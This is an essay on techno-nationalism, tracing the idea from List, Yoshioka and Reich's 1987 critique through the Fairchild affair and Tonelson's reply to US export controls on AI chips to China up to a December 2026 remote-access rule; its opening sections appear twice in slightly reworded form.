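# Techno-nationalism: treating AI as a contest of national power

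## What is techno-nationalism, and where does the idea come from?

Techno-nationalism is the view that a nation's security and wealth depend on leading, owning or guarding key technologies. Governments that act on it subsidise domestic firms, stop foreigners from buying them and restrict what they may sell abroad. Techno-globalism is the opposing view, that a nation gains most when technology, capital and talent cross borders freely. Americans began to argue in these terms in the late 1980s, when they feared Japanese competition in memory chips. They now use the same terms to argue about artificial intelligence and China.

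Much of the current argument is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Building AGI takes compute, the computing power that companies use to train and run AI, which comes mostly from specialised chips. A race framing describes AI development as a contest between countries that one will win. Techno-nationalists and their critics now disagree mainly about whether that framing is accurate or wise.

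### The idea and the word

The idea is much older than the word. The chapter *Techno-Nationalism* (2024) traces it to Friedrich List, the nineteenth-century German economist who wanted states to build up their "productive power", and to the Japanese leaders who adopted his programme late in that century under the slogan *fukoku kyohei*, "rich nation, strong army". The political scientist Richard Samuels later drew his account of techno-nationalism from this history. Park's *The Review Article on Technonationalism* summarises that account as the belief that a country must make foreign technologies its own, spread them through its economy and nurture the capacity to produce new ones. China has its own version. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2017), its leaders have regarded technology as strategic since about the time of the Korean War, so Xi Jinping's technology programmes continue a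 long-held view.

Yoshioka (1984) used the term "techno-nationalism" in *Science and Technology at the Turning-Point* for the doctrine that justified a change he saw under way in Japan, from research that served private industry to research that served national security. He contrasted this doctrine with the Japanese government's first White Paper on science and technology, from 1958, which sought independence from foreign technology but explicitly refused to follow the Western powers in developing science for defence. By the early 1980s, he thought, Japan still wanted independence but was becoming less opposed to defence research. Writers usually credit the term to Robert Reich, then a lecturer in public policy at Harvard and later Bill Clinton's labor secretary, and Park wrongly calls his 1987 article in *The Atlantic*, "The Rise of Techno-Nationalism", the first use.

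So the word began as a Japanese critic's name for a Japanese tendency. Reich turned it on Washington.

### Reich and the Fairchild affair

He was responding to an attempted takeover. Fujitsu, the Japanese electronics company, wanted to buy Fairchild, a Californian chipmaker whose components went into military equipment, including the communications systems that control nuclear missiles. Park recounts that Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger, Commerce Secretary Malcolm Baldrige and the CIA asked the White House to stop the sale, and Fujitsu gave up in March 1987. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, lists similar measures from the same period: a chip trade agreement with Japan in 1986, a Pentagon advisory report on dependence on foreign semiconductors in February 1987 and trade sanctions that April. The mood in industry was bleak. Time's *Battle for The Future* quoted the chairman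 of an American trade association: "The Japanese are eating their way up the electronics food chain".

The veto achieved less than it seemed to. Within days, *Stopping the High-Tech Giveaway* (Prokesch, 1987) reported that Fujitsu and Fairchild planned to exchange technology and manufacture jointly instead. Officials had blocked the purchase because they feared Japan would gain American know-how, but a contract between the companies could now transfer much the same knowledge.

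Reich's complaint in these years was that Americans invented well but were slow to turn inventions into products. If he was right, guarding the inventions addresses the wrong problem. He also doubted that grand scientific projects would solve it. The Reagan administration favoured such projects, and in January 1987 it backed a $6 billion particle accelerator, which the energy secretary presented as a matter of American leadership and competitiveness (Franklin, 1987, *New York Times*). In *The Quiet Path to Technological Preeminence* (1989), Reich urged the government to stop relying on ambitious research projects and speed the commercial use of new technologies "wherever they may be developed". He also wanted Americans to see the Pacific once more as an ocean of opportunity, according to the Los Angeles Times profile *A Plea to Revamp National Psyche*. These views make it very likely that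 he chose the name to criticise the policy.

Later writers mostly dropped the criticism. Park's survey presents the economist Laura Tyson as an advocate of a cautious, selective form of techno-nationalism, and Sylvia Ostry and Richard Nelson as using the term for the ways rich countries in general favour their own high-tech firms.

### What Reich had said before, and what he said next

A year before the *Atlantic* essay, Reich had sounded rather like the officials he criticised in it. In *Joint Ventures with Japan Give Away Our Future*, Reich and Mankin (1986) looked at 33 joint ventures in consumer electronics and found that in roughly 70 percent of them the American partner only sold and distributed a Japanese product. They also found that components made overseas accounted for $625 of the roughly $860 it cost to manufacture an IBM personal computer.

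Reich and Mankin worried that a firm that hands over production also loses the ability to develop future products, because engineers learn how to improve a complicated product and design the next one by making it. Westinghouse had closed a television-tube factory in New York State, and when it wanted to reopen the plant ten years later, it needed Toshiba's technology because its own engineers had fallen too far behind. Managers had a reason to make such deals. Workers take their experience with them when they leave, so the firm that pays for it can't be sure of a return, and society gains more from the investment than the shareholders do. Reich and Mankin therefore wanted the government to bear part of the cost, for instance through a tax credit for investment in workers' skills.

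The money was to go to any company making complex products in the United States with American workers, wherever it had its headquarters, so the proposal was less techno-nationalist than it sounds. Reich already cared more about where the work was done than about who owned the firm. He made this the main point of "Who Is Us?", published in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1990. He argued that multinational companies put research and manufacturing wherever they find qualified people, so a nation's prosperity no longer follows that of "its" companies, and policy should improve the workforce.

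Reich applied the argument to foreign takeovers in his next book, *The Work of Nations*, in a passage that the Los Angeles Times published as *Biting Hands That Feed Us* (1991). His examples were three American firms that foreigners had bought in 1989. One was Arco Solar, which had spent twelve years and $200 million trying to lead the world in solar cells before its American parent lost patience and sold it to Siemens. Reich pointed out that the scientists and their knowledge stayed in America, under an owner less anxious for quick profits.

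Reich's position changed on production, not ownership. In 1986 he thought that a country lost the ability to invent by sending production abroad. In 1991 he was content for the new owners to ship inventions to whoever could manufacture them "cheapest and best". He does not explain in the passage why his earlier argument no longer held. Vinsel (2025), in *Join us in preparing people for tomorrow's jobs*, sees this change as part of a longer move from the industrial policy Reich championed in the early 1980s to a faith in education and training. Vinsel finds the evidence for that faith weak. While Reich, as labor secretary, was promising technical jobs, his own department's statisticians projected that the fastest-growing occupations would be two kinds of home health aide.

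### Tonelson's reply

By 1995 Congress was threatening to close many of the government's technology programmes, and Alan Tonelson, a fellow at the Economic Strategy Institute in Washington, thought Reich's arguments were partly to blame. In *The Perils of Techno-Globalism*, Tonelson (1995) first challenged their factual basis. American multinationals did 8.7 percent of their research and development abroad in 1982 and still only 12.7 percent in 1991. Foreign-owned firms accounted for less than a sixth of business research within the United States. Only 15 percent of foreign investment in the country during the 1980s paid for anything new, and the rest bought existing businesses. An article in The American Prospect made a similar case, noting that the share of the thousand largest firms with a non-American director fell from 17 percent in 1982 to 12 percent in 1990.

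These figures weaken the claim that companies had already lost their nationality more than the claim that they were losing it, since a rise from 8.7 to 12.7 percent in nine years is not small.

Tonelson's deeper argument is that the terms of interdependence depend on power, and can be bad. Britain sold manufactures and its thirteen American colonies sold raw materials, so each depended on the other, but the colonists would have stayed poor and subordinate had they accepted the arrangement. When countries disagree about how trade, investment or research should work, somebody's preferences have to win, and in Tonelson's view "only national power can ultimately decide which". The same applies within international organisations, because their members keep bargaining. A country that gives up its own restrictions first also gives up its means of persuading others to drop theirs.

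I find no good answer to this in Reich's passage on takeovers, where he treats other nations' efforts as adding to the world's wealth.

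## What is techno-nationalism, and where does the idea come from?

Techno-nationalism is the view that a nation's security and wealth depend on leading in, owning or guarding key technologies. Governments that act on it subsidise domestic firms, stop foreigners from buying them and restrict what those firms may sell abroad. Techno-globalism is the opposing view, that a nation gains most when technology, capital and talent cross borders freely. Americans began to argue in these terms in the late 1980s, when they feared Japan as a rival in memory chips, and they now argue in the same terms about artificial intelligence and China.

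Much of the present argument is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Building it takes compute, the computing power that companies use to train and run AI. Compute comes mostly from specialised chips. A race framing describes AI development as a contest between countries that one of them will win. Techno-nationalists and their critics disagree about whether that framing is accurate or wise.

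### The idea and the word

The idea is much older than the word. The chapter *Techno-Nationalism* (2024) traces it to Friedrich List, the nineteenth-century German economist who wanted states to build their "productive power", and to the Japanese leaders who adopted his programme late in that century under the slogan *fukoku kyohei*, "rich nation, strong army". The political scientist Richard Samuels later drew his account of techno-nationalism from this history. Park's *The Review Article on Technonationalism* summarises that account as the belief that a country must make foreign technologies its own, spread them through its economy and nurture the capacity to produce new ones. China has its own version of techno-nationalism, and Xi Jinping's technology programmes continue a long-standing view: according to the Carnegie Endowment (2017), Chinese leaders have regarded technology as strategic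 since about the time of the Korean War.

The term "techno-nationalism" was in print by 1984, when Yoshioka used it in *Science and Technology at the Turning-Point* to write about Japan. Writers usually credit it to Robert Reich, later Bill Clinton's labor secretary, who published "The Rise of Techno-Nationalism" in *The Atlantic* in 1987, and Park mistakenly calls this the first use. Yoshioka meant the doctrine that justified a shift he saw in Japan from research that served private industry to research that served national security. He contrasted it with the Japanese government's first White Paper on science and technology, from 1958, which supported independence from foreign technology but opposed following the Western powers in developing science for defence. He thought that by the early 1980s the wish for independence had survived but the opposition to defence research was weakening.

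So a Japanese critic had the word before Reich did, and used it of his own country. Reich turned it on Washington.

### Reich and the Fairchild affair

He was responding to an attempt by Fujitsu, the Japanese electronics company, to buy Fairchild, an American chipmaker whose components went into military equipment, including the communications systems that control nuclear missiles. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger, Commerce Secretary Malcolm Baldrige and the CIA asked the White House to stop the sale, as Park recounts, and in March 1987 Fujitsu gave up. The US government took similar measures before and after. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, lists a chip trade agreement with Japan in 1986, a Pentagon advisory report on dependence on foreign semiconductors in February 1987 and trade sanctions that April. The mood in industry was bleak, and in Time's *Battle for The Future*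 the chairman of an electronics trade association complained that the Japanese were "eating their way up the electronics food chain".

Within days of the veto, Prokesch (1987) reported in *Stopping the High-Tech Giveaway* that Fujitsu and Fairchild planned to exchange technology and manufacture jointly instead. Officials had blocked the purchase partly because they feared that know-how would pass to Japan, but much the same know-how could now pass by contract.

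In these years Reich complained that Americans invented well but were slow to turn inventions into products. If that is right, guarding the inventions would not fix the problem. He also doubted that grand scientific projects would fix it. The Reagan administration favoured such projects, and in January 1987 it backed a $6 billion particle accelerator, which the energy secretary presented as a matter of American leadership and competitiveness (Franklin, 1987, *New York Times*). In *The Quiet Path to Technological Preeminence* (1989), Reich urged the government to stop relying on ambitious research projects and to speed the commercial use of new technologies "wherever they may be developed". He also wanted Americans to see the Pacific once more as an ocean of opportunity, according to a *Los Angeles Times* profile, *A Plea to Revamp National Psyche*. These views make it very likely that he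 chose the name "techno-nationalism" to criticise the policy.

Later writers mostly dropped the criticism. Park's survey presents the economist Laura Tyson as an advocate of a cautious, selective version of techno-nationalism, while Sylvia Ostry and Richard Nelson use the term for the ways rich countries in general favour their own high-tech firms.

### What Reich had said before, and what he said next

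A year before the *Atlantic* essay, Reich had sounded rather like the officials he was about to criticise. In *Joint Ventures with Japan Give Away Our Future*, Reich and Mankin (1986) looked at 33 joint ventures in consumer electronics and found that in roughly 70 percent of them the American partner only sold and distributed a Japanese product. They also found that overseas components accounted for $625 of the roughly $860 it cost to manufacture an IBM personal computer.

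Reich and Mankin worried that a firm that hands over production also gives up its future products, because engineers who make a complicated product get better at making it and learn how to design the next one. Westinghouse had closed a television-tube factory in New York State, and when it planned to reopen the plant ten years later, it needed Toshiba's technology because its own engineers had fallen too far behind. Managers had a sensible reason to make such deals. Workers take their experience with them when they leave, so the firm that pays for it cannot be sure of the return, and society gains more from the investment than the shareholders do. Reich and Mankin therefore wanted the government to bear part of the cost, for instance through a tax credit for investment in workers' skills.

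Reich's proposal differed from plain techno-nationalism because the money was to go to any company making complex products in the United States with American workers, wherever it had its headquarters. He already cared more about where people did the work than about who owned the firm. "Who Is Us?", published in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1990, made this the main point. Reich argued that multinational companies put research and manufacturing wherever they find qualified people, so a nation's prosperity no longer follows that of "its" companies, and policy should improve the workforce.

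Reich applied the argument to foreign takeovers in his next book, *The Work of Nations*. The Los Angeles Times ran the passage as *Biting Hands That Feed Us* (1991). His examples were three American firms that foreigners had bought in 1989. One was Arco Solar, which had spent twelve years and $200 million trying to lead the world in solar cells before its American parent lost patience and sold it to Siemens. Reich pointed out that the scientists and their knowledge stayed in America, and that the new owner was simply less anxious for quick profits.

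Reich did change his mind about sending production abroad, though not about ownership. In 1986 he thought that a country that did so lost the ability to invent. By 1991 he was content for the new owners to ship inventions to whoever could manufacture them "cheapest and best", and he did not explain why his earlier argument no longer held. Vinsel (2025), in *Join us in preparing people for tomorrow's jobs*, places the change within a longer move from the industrial policy Reich championed in the early 1980s to a faith in education and training. Vinsel is unimpressed by the evidence for that faith. While Reich, as labor secretary, was promising technical jobs, his department's statisticians projected that the fastest-growing occupations would be two kinds of home health aide.

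### Tonelson's reply

By 1995 Congress was threatening to close many of the government's technology programmes, and Alan Tonelson, a fellow at the Economic Strategy Institute, thought Reich's arguments were partly to blame. In *The Perils of Techno-Globalism* (1995), he disputed their factual basis. American multinationals did 8.7 percent of their research and development abroad in 1982 and only 12.7 percent in 1991. Foreign-owned firms accounted for less than a sixth of business research within the United States. An article in *The American Prospect* made a similar case, noting that the share of the thousand largest firms with a non-American director fell from 17 percent in 1982 to 12 percent in 1990.

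These figures weaken the claim that companies had already lost their nationality more than the claim that they were losing it, since a rise from 8.7 to 12.7 percent in nine years is not small.

Tonelson's deeper argument is that national power decides the terms on which countries depend on each other, and that those terms can be bad. Britain and its thirteen American colonies were interdependent, with Britain selling manufactures and the colonies selling raw materials, but the colonists would have stayed subordinate and grown slowly had they kept to that arrangement. When countries disagree about how trade or investment should work, "only national power can ultimately decide which preferences prevail". This is also true within international organisations, because their members keep bargaining there. A country that drops its own restrictions first also gives up its means of persuading others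 to drop theirs.

Reich had no answer to this in his passage on takeovers, where he treated other nations' ambitions simply as additions to the world's wealth. But Tonelson, who showed why a country might want technological power, said that the particular measures mattered less than the rationale, and the rationale is not much help if the measures don't produce that power.

### What the measures of the 1980s did

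Washington had by then tried several such measures. Sematech, founded in 1987, was a consortium of American chip and equipment makers that received Defense Department money. The Exon-Florio amendment of 1988 let the president block foreign investments that could harm national security, on the advice of a government committee known as CFIUS. Super 301, a clause in that year's trade bill, widened the government's power to punish trade practices it thought unfair.

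In *U.S.-Japan Technology Policy Coordination*, Schoff (2020) judges that Sematech and the Super 301 cases had "only a marginal effect". Sematech began admitting foreign members in 1996 as federal money dwindled. Several of the Super 301 cases concerned products, such as a common type of memory chip, that newer technology soon overtook. CFIUS opened fifteen investigations between 1988 and 1992 and four in the next decade. American firms recovered, in Schoff's view, because they innovated and competed well. He adds that protectionists in the 1980s worried that Motorola would give too much chip technology to Toshiba, but neither company stayed at the front of the industry. Officials in Washington and Tokyo were guarding the technologies they knew about and did not foresee the internet or the smartphone.

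Park reads the same history the other way, arguing that American pressure won back the lead in chips. Park mainly credits the 1986 agreement, which the two governments renewed in 1991 with a target of 20 percent for the American share of the Japanese market, but offers little evidence beyond the order of events. Schoff gives a reason why the measures fell short, though he doesn't estimate what would have happened without them. The CFIUS count shows how often officials used their power, but not how many buyers it deterred. This evidence is thin, but "marginal" is a fair reading of it. Schoff also allows that the episode did America some good by turning its leaders' attention to competitiveness and education.

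Tonelson had conceded that techno-nationalism and techno-globalism are both ideologies, and claimed only that his own was the realistic one. The historian David Edgerton makes a more basic objection in "The Contradictions of Techno-Nationalism and Techno-Globalism" (2007), arguing that neither describes how technology spreads. Techno-nationalists assume that a country grows rich on its own inventions. But most of the technology used in any country came from somewhere else, so a country's growth need not rise with its research spending. Italy, for example, caught up with Britain in income per head while spending far less on research. Techno-globalists repeatedly claim that a new machine has made nations obsolete. They said this of the aeroplane and the radio, which states soon used to arm themselves and address their own citizens.

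Edgerton makes a strong case that economic growth depends more on diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday use, than on invention. His argument applies less to security, because a country can prosper using foreign technology and still be in trouble if the supplier is hostile.

### From Japan to China, and from chips to AI

Japan, an American ally, made concessions in the 1980s. It let its currency rise in 1985, cut tariffs and built factories in North America. Few officials in Washington expect the same of China, Schoff writes. They accuse it of stealing intellectual property worth up to $600 billion a year, and they fear that its army will get whatever its companies develop. Definitions of techno-nationalism have widened accordingly. The Hinrich Foundation's *Techno-nationalism and its impact on geopolitics and trade* (2023) ties a nation's technology to its social stability as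 well as to its security and prosperity. The Asian Century Institute's *Techno-nationalism* (2025) reviews a book by the analyst Alex Capri, who also includes disinformation.

The think tank New America contrasts today's techno-nationalism with the techno-optimism it replaced. Early this century, American officials expected the internet to spread democracy, trade and competition. They wanted to advance American interests as much as their successors do, but thought openness would achieve this. Their successors think openness helps the country's rival. That is the reasoning behind American export controls on advanced chips, which ban sales to named countries or require a license for them.

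Schoff gives two reasons why the new version may last. First, governments are in something like a prisoners' dilemma, where each side does better by looking after itself whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. If many countries guard their technology, growth suffers everywhere, but a country that stays open alone is worst off. Second, in fields such as AI, a country with a big early lead might gain power so fast that nobody could catch up. Americans once feared something similar of Japan. Frey (2025) recalls in *How America outcompeted Japan* that Silicon Valley looked finished after American firms left the market for memory chips. Anyone who believes in the AI race therefore has to show that AI differs from memory chips, as the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner tried to do in 2024.

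Ian Hogarth, a British investor who later chaired his government's AI Safety Institute, applied the idea to AI in his 2018 essay "AI Nationalism". He predicted that progress in machine learning would disrupt economies and armies so much that governments would have to back national champions, block foreign takeovers and compete for researchers. His cautionary example was DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google had bought in 2014 without objection from the British government. He expected the resulting arms race to bring AGI sooner. Like Yoshioka and Reich, he distrusted the nationalism he described. He called it a dangerous path and hoped that countries would eventually move past it and treat AI as a global public good.

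## What have the United States and China done to treat AI as national power?

When Hogarth published his essay in 2018, China already had a national plan for AI. The State Council, China's cabinet, had issued the New Generation AI Development Plan in July 2017. Under the plan, China was to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, when its core AI industry should be worth more than a trillion yuan. The plan followed Made in China 2025, an industrial programme that the State Council announced in 2015. That programme covered ten sectors, including information technology, robots and aircraft, and aimed for Chinese suppliers to provide 70 percent of core components and materials by 2025.

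Later plans put more weight on diffusion. The State Council launched the AI+ initiative in August 2025 to get AI into factories, laboratories, hospitals and government offices. Its targets are for the uptake of AI devices and agents to pass 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, though it is unclear what would count towards either figure. According to *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026), the 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, makes robotics a priority and calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome American export controls, above all in semiconductors. These policies resemble the techno-nationalism that Samuels described in Japan.

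### Is Beijing racing to AGI?

Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers see AI as a general-purpose technology that will improve many industries and services, and that AGI is not their goal. In his view, they are running several races at once, in efficiency, adoption and machines that act in the physical world. Chinese laboratories give away many of their models, so developers from Japan to Africa build on them, and Airbnb's customer service relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. The only Chinese effort Chan compares to the Manhattan Project is the drive for a self-sufficient chip industry.

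Some Chinese companies do aim at AGI. Chan names DeepSeek and Alibaba, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a step towards superintelligence, AI far more capable than people in almost every field. It is less clear whether the state shares that aim. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean "artificial general intelligence" or merely "general-purpose AI". The city of Beijing published measures to promote it the next month.

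Chinese laboratories' methods also don't show clearly whether they want to race, because the laboratories lack chips and money. They build models that use only a fraction of their parameters for each piece of text, they store numbers less precisely to save memory, and some train on the outputs of better American models, a practice called distillation. A laboratory with no interest in racing might do all this, but so would one that wanted to race and lacked the means. Chan himself attributes China's priorities partly to these shortages, so the priorities might change if the shortages eased.

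The 2017 plan is better evidence, since the State Council wrote it five years before Washington restricted AI chips across the board, and it already measured success largely by the size of the AI industry. Beijing has also been willing to slow its own companies down, requiring them since 2023 to register chatbots and similar services before offering them to the public. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment argued in 2025 that Chinese leaders tighten control over AI when they feel confident and loosen it when they feel behind. A government that believed the first country to reach AGI would win everything would probably not behave this way. The public record suggests that Beijing mainly wants diffusion and self-reliance, and leaves the pursuit of AGI to companies. A secret programme is possible, but one on the American scale would need a great many chips that China does not have.

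### How the American controls work

Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as its chair. In its final report, in March 2021, the commission warned that America was not ready to defend itself or compete in the AI era and that China could overtake it within a decade. The commission wanted the country to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chipmaking, partly by agreeing with the Netherlands and Japan to withhold the machines that print the finest circuits.

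In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the machines used to make them. The first aim, according to *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, was to "strangle the Chinese AI and supercomputing industries". China's policy of "military-civil fusion" is meant to give its army the best commercial AI, so a ban on sales to the army alone would achieve little. BIS therefore applied the controls to the whole country.

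BIS gives each chip a score. It multiplies the trillions of operations the chip can perform in a second by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on. Under the 2022 rule a seller needed a licence to send a chip to China if the chip scored 4,800 or more and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. BIS would normally refuse the licence. The second test was there because training a large model means splitting the work among thousands of chips, which must constantly pass results to one another. Nvidia designs its chips in California but has them made in Taiwan, so BIS also claimed authority over foreign-made chips that depend on American technology. Another part of the rule restricted equipment for Chinese factories making processors at 14 or 16 nanometres or below. (A smaller number means a newer process that fits more transistors into the same space.)

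Nvidia's best chip for China at the time, the A100, failed both tests. Nvidia slowed the chip's connections to 400 gigabytes a second, left its processing power unchanged and sold it as the A800. According to The Republic of Agora (2025), BIS later concluded that such chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* finds that the officials behind the original rule underestimated how much a buyer could do by combining many weaker chips. It also finds that they relied too much on connection speed, which a manufacturer could understate or leave adjustable after the sale.

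In October 2023 BIS removed the connection test, as Access Partnership's *Access Alert* reported, and added a density test, which divides the score by the chip's area in square millimetres. The density test stops buyers from getting round the limit with many small, powerful chips. The new rule restricted all chips that scored at least 4,800, those that scored at least 2,400 with a density of at least 1.6, and those that scored at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scores 2,368 and has a density of 2.9.

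| Nvidia chip | Score | Connection speed (GB per second) | Density | Restricted by the 2022 tests? | Restricted by the 2023 tests? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No | No |
| H200 | 15,832 | 900 | 19.4 | Yes | Yes |

The H20 was a poor chip for training, but it had fast memory, which matters a great deal when a company runs a finished model for its customers. The tests measured processing, so they did not account for memory speed.

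The restrictions on machines had gaps too. In September 2023 Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, began selling a phone with a 7-nanometre processor from SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. SMIC could not buy the most advanced lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes, so it exposed each layer several times on older ones, a method that works but is slow and ruins many chips. BIS tightened the rules again in December 2024, restricting the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need and, as CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* describes, adding 140 companies and other organisations to its list of restricted buyers.

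### Trump and the case for selling

The Biden administration's last big measure was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have sorted every country into tiers and set licensing terms for each tier. Chip companies and allied governments protested, and in May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule.

The Trump administration's policy on chip sales to China was less steady. It halted sales of Nvidia's H20 in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of the revenue from those sales. Between the reversal and that deal, the White House published its AI Action Plan, titled *Winning the Race*. The plan proposed to export complete packages of American chips, models and software to friendly countries, encourage open American models, and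 enforce the chip controls on rivals more strictly. It was therefore techno-nationalist both in promoting American technology abroad and in restricting rivals' access to chips.

The H20 decision extended the sales to China. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in July 2025 that the aim was to sell Chinese developers enough American technology, though not the best of it, to get them addicted. Developers who write their software for Nvidia's chips find it hard to switch. If they stay with Nvidia, Huawei loses both revenue and the customers who would find the faults in its products. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, called conceding the Chinese market "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

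In January 2026 the administration went further. In its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for the H200 and similar chips and began judging each application separately. The H200 scores more than three times the 2022 limit and nearly seven times as much as the H20. The chips had to pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan so that the government could collect a 25 percent tariff.

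The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues against selling H200 chips to China. Three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. That would help Chinese laboratories catch up with American ones, and help Chinese companies build data centres abroad that compete with American ones.

Each Nvidia chip sold in China weakens Huawei if Huawei lacks customers, but if Huawei already sells nearly everything it can make, Nvidia's chips only add to China's total supply. The evidence favours the second view, at least for the next few years. Chan says China's main bottleneck is factory capacity for advanced chips, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, points to a shortage of high-bandwidth memory. The argument for selling is stronger over a longer period, since Chan also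 finds that the controls have pushed Chinese laboratories to work with Huawei and its rival Cambricon on software that doesn't depend on American technology.

Lutnick's strategy also needed Beijing's cooperation, which it mostly did not get. In July a US official told Congress that there had been only "minimal exports" of the H200, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Several large internet companies received about 10,000 chips each, but Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports, and by November some 600,000 chips were sitting in Hong Kong. The same article reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of the licensed chips to China in the quarter to late October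 and then stopped shipping them, without giving a reason. Chinese companies wanted the chips, but their government preferred a shortage to dependence, much as Tonelson would have advised.

### The rules in December 2026

By then Chinese companies could also use American chips by renting them abroad. The original controls covered shipments, but a Beijing company that trains a model in a Malaysian data centre imports no chips. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls such remote access the "path of least resistance" for restricted buyers. Officials were forced to address the practice by the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers and that the authorities suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Huang resigned in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to Megaspeed's former head.

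BIS issued a new rule the following week, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that "significant" means chips with a combined score above 12 million. About 760 H200s would reach that limit, and leading laboratories train with many thousands. Operators cannot avoid the rule by splitting the chips among linked sites, or by buying them for one purpose and later renting them to a Chinese customer. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. BIS exempted the recommendation systems that shops and social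 media companies use.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. It exempts chips going to companies headquartered in the United States, or whose ultimate parent is, if the exporter reports the shipments. It also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule. Its text uses "Super Intelligence" throughout because a recent executive order replaced "artificial intelligence" with that term in official use. The term is not a claim about how capable the systems are.

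The administration remains divided. BIS is part of the Commerce Department, but its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had just accused Commerce of acting too late against Megaspeed. The Associated Press's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reported that Trump, who left that day for a trip on which he expected to meet Xi, suggested that Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China.

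Congress wants to limit such discretion. In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported a move to add three measures to the annual defence bill. The AI Overwatch Act would let Congress review licences for advanced chips, the Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department track where chips go, and the MATCH Act would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on chipmaking equipment. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures on 3 December, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that they would ban sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. The measures are not yet law, and the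 H200 remains legal to sell with a licence, though Nvidia is not selling it and Beijing is allowing few imports of it.

### Have the controls worked?

The controls were supposed to keep China behind in AI, and China is behind. In April Chan estimated the gap between the best Chinese and American models at several months or more, and he thinks the controls have slowed Chinese laboratories. But the laboratories are also short of money, so some of the gap would exist without controls. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. Smuggling, rented chips and distillation have also helped China keep up, which means the size of the gap does not show what well-enforced controls could do.

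Comparing data centres gives a more direct measure of what the controls affect. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, had about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the SpaceX site in Tennessee that is the largest in the world. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the Chinese site's capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips and projects 141,000 by early 2028. Electricity is not the obstacle, since China added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025. The estimate shows that a company that has to rely on Chinese chips cannot yet build at the American scale. Because it covers only one site in each country and leaves out what Chinese companies rent abroad, it does not measure China's total computing power. It also does not separate the effect of the controls from the head start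 that Nvidia and its Taiwanese manufacturer already had.

The best evidence on whether the export controls have an effect is Epoch's research on memory, because it connects a particular shortage to something BIS restricted. Epoch estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028, as Chinese production grows. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. With that much memory, the weakness of each chip would matter more, since Huawei cannot get the machines to make better ones. These forecasts depend on how fast Chinese factories improve, but they strongly suggest that the controls have some effect.

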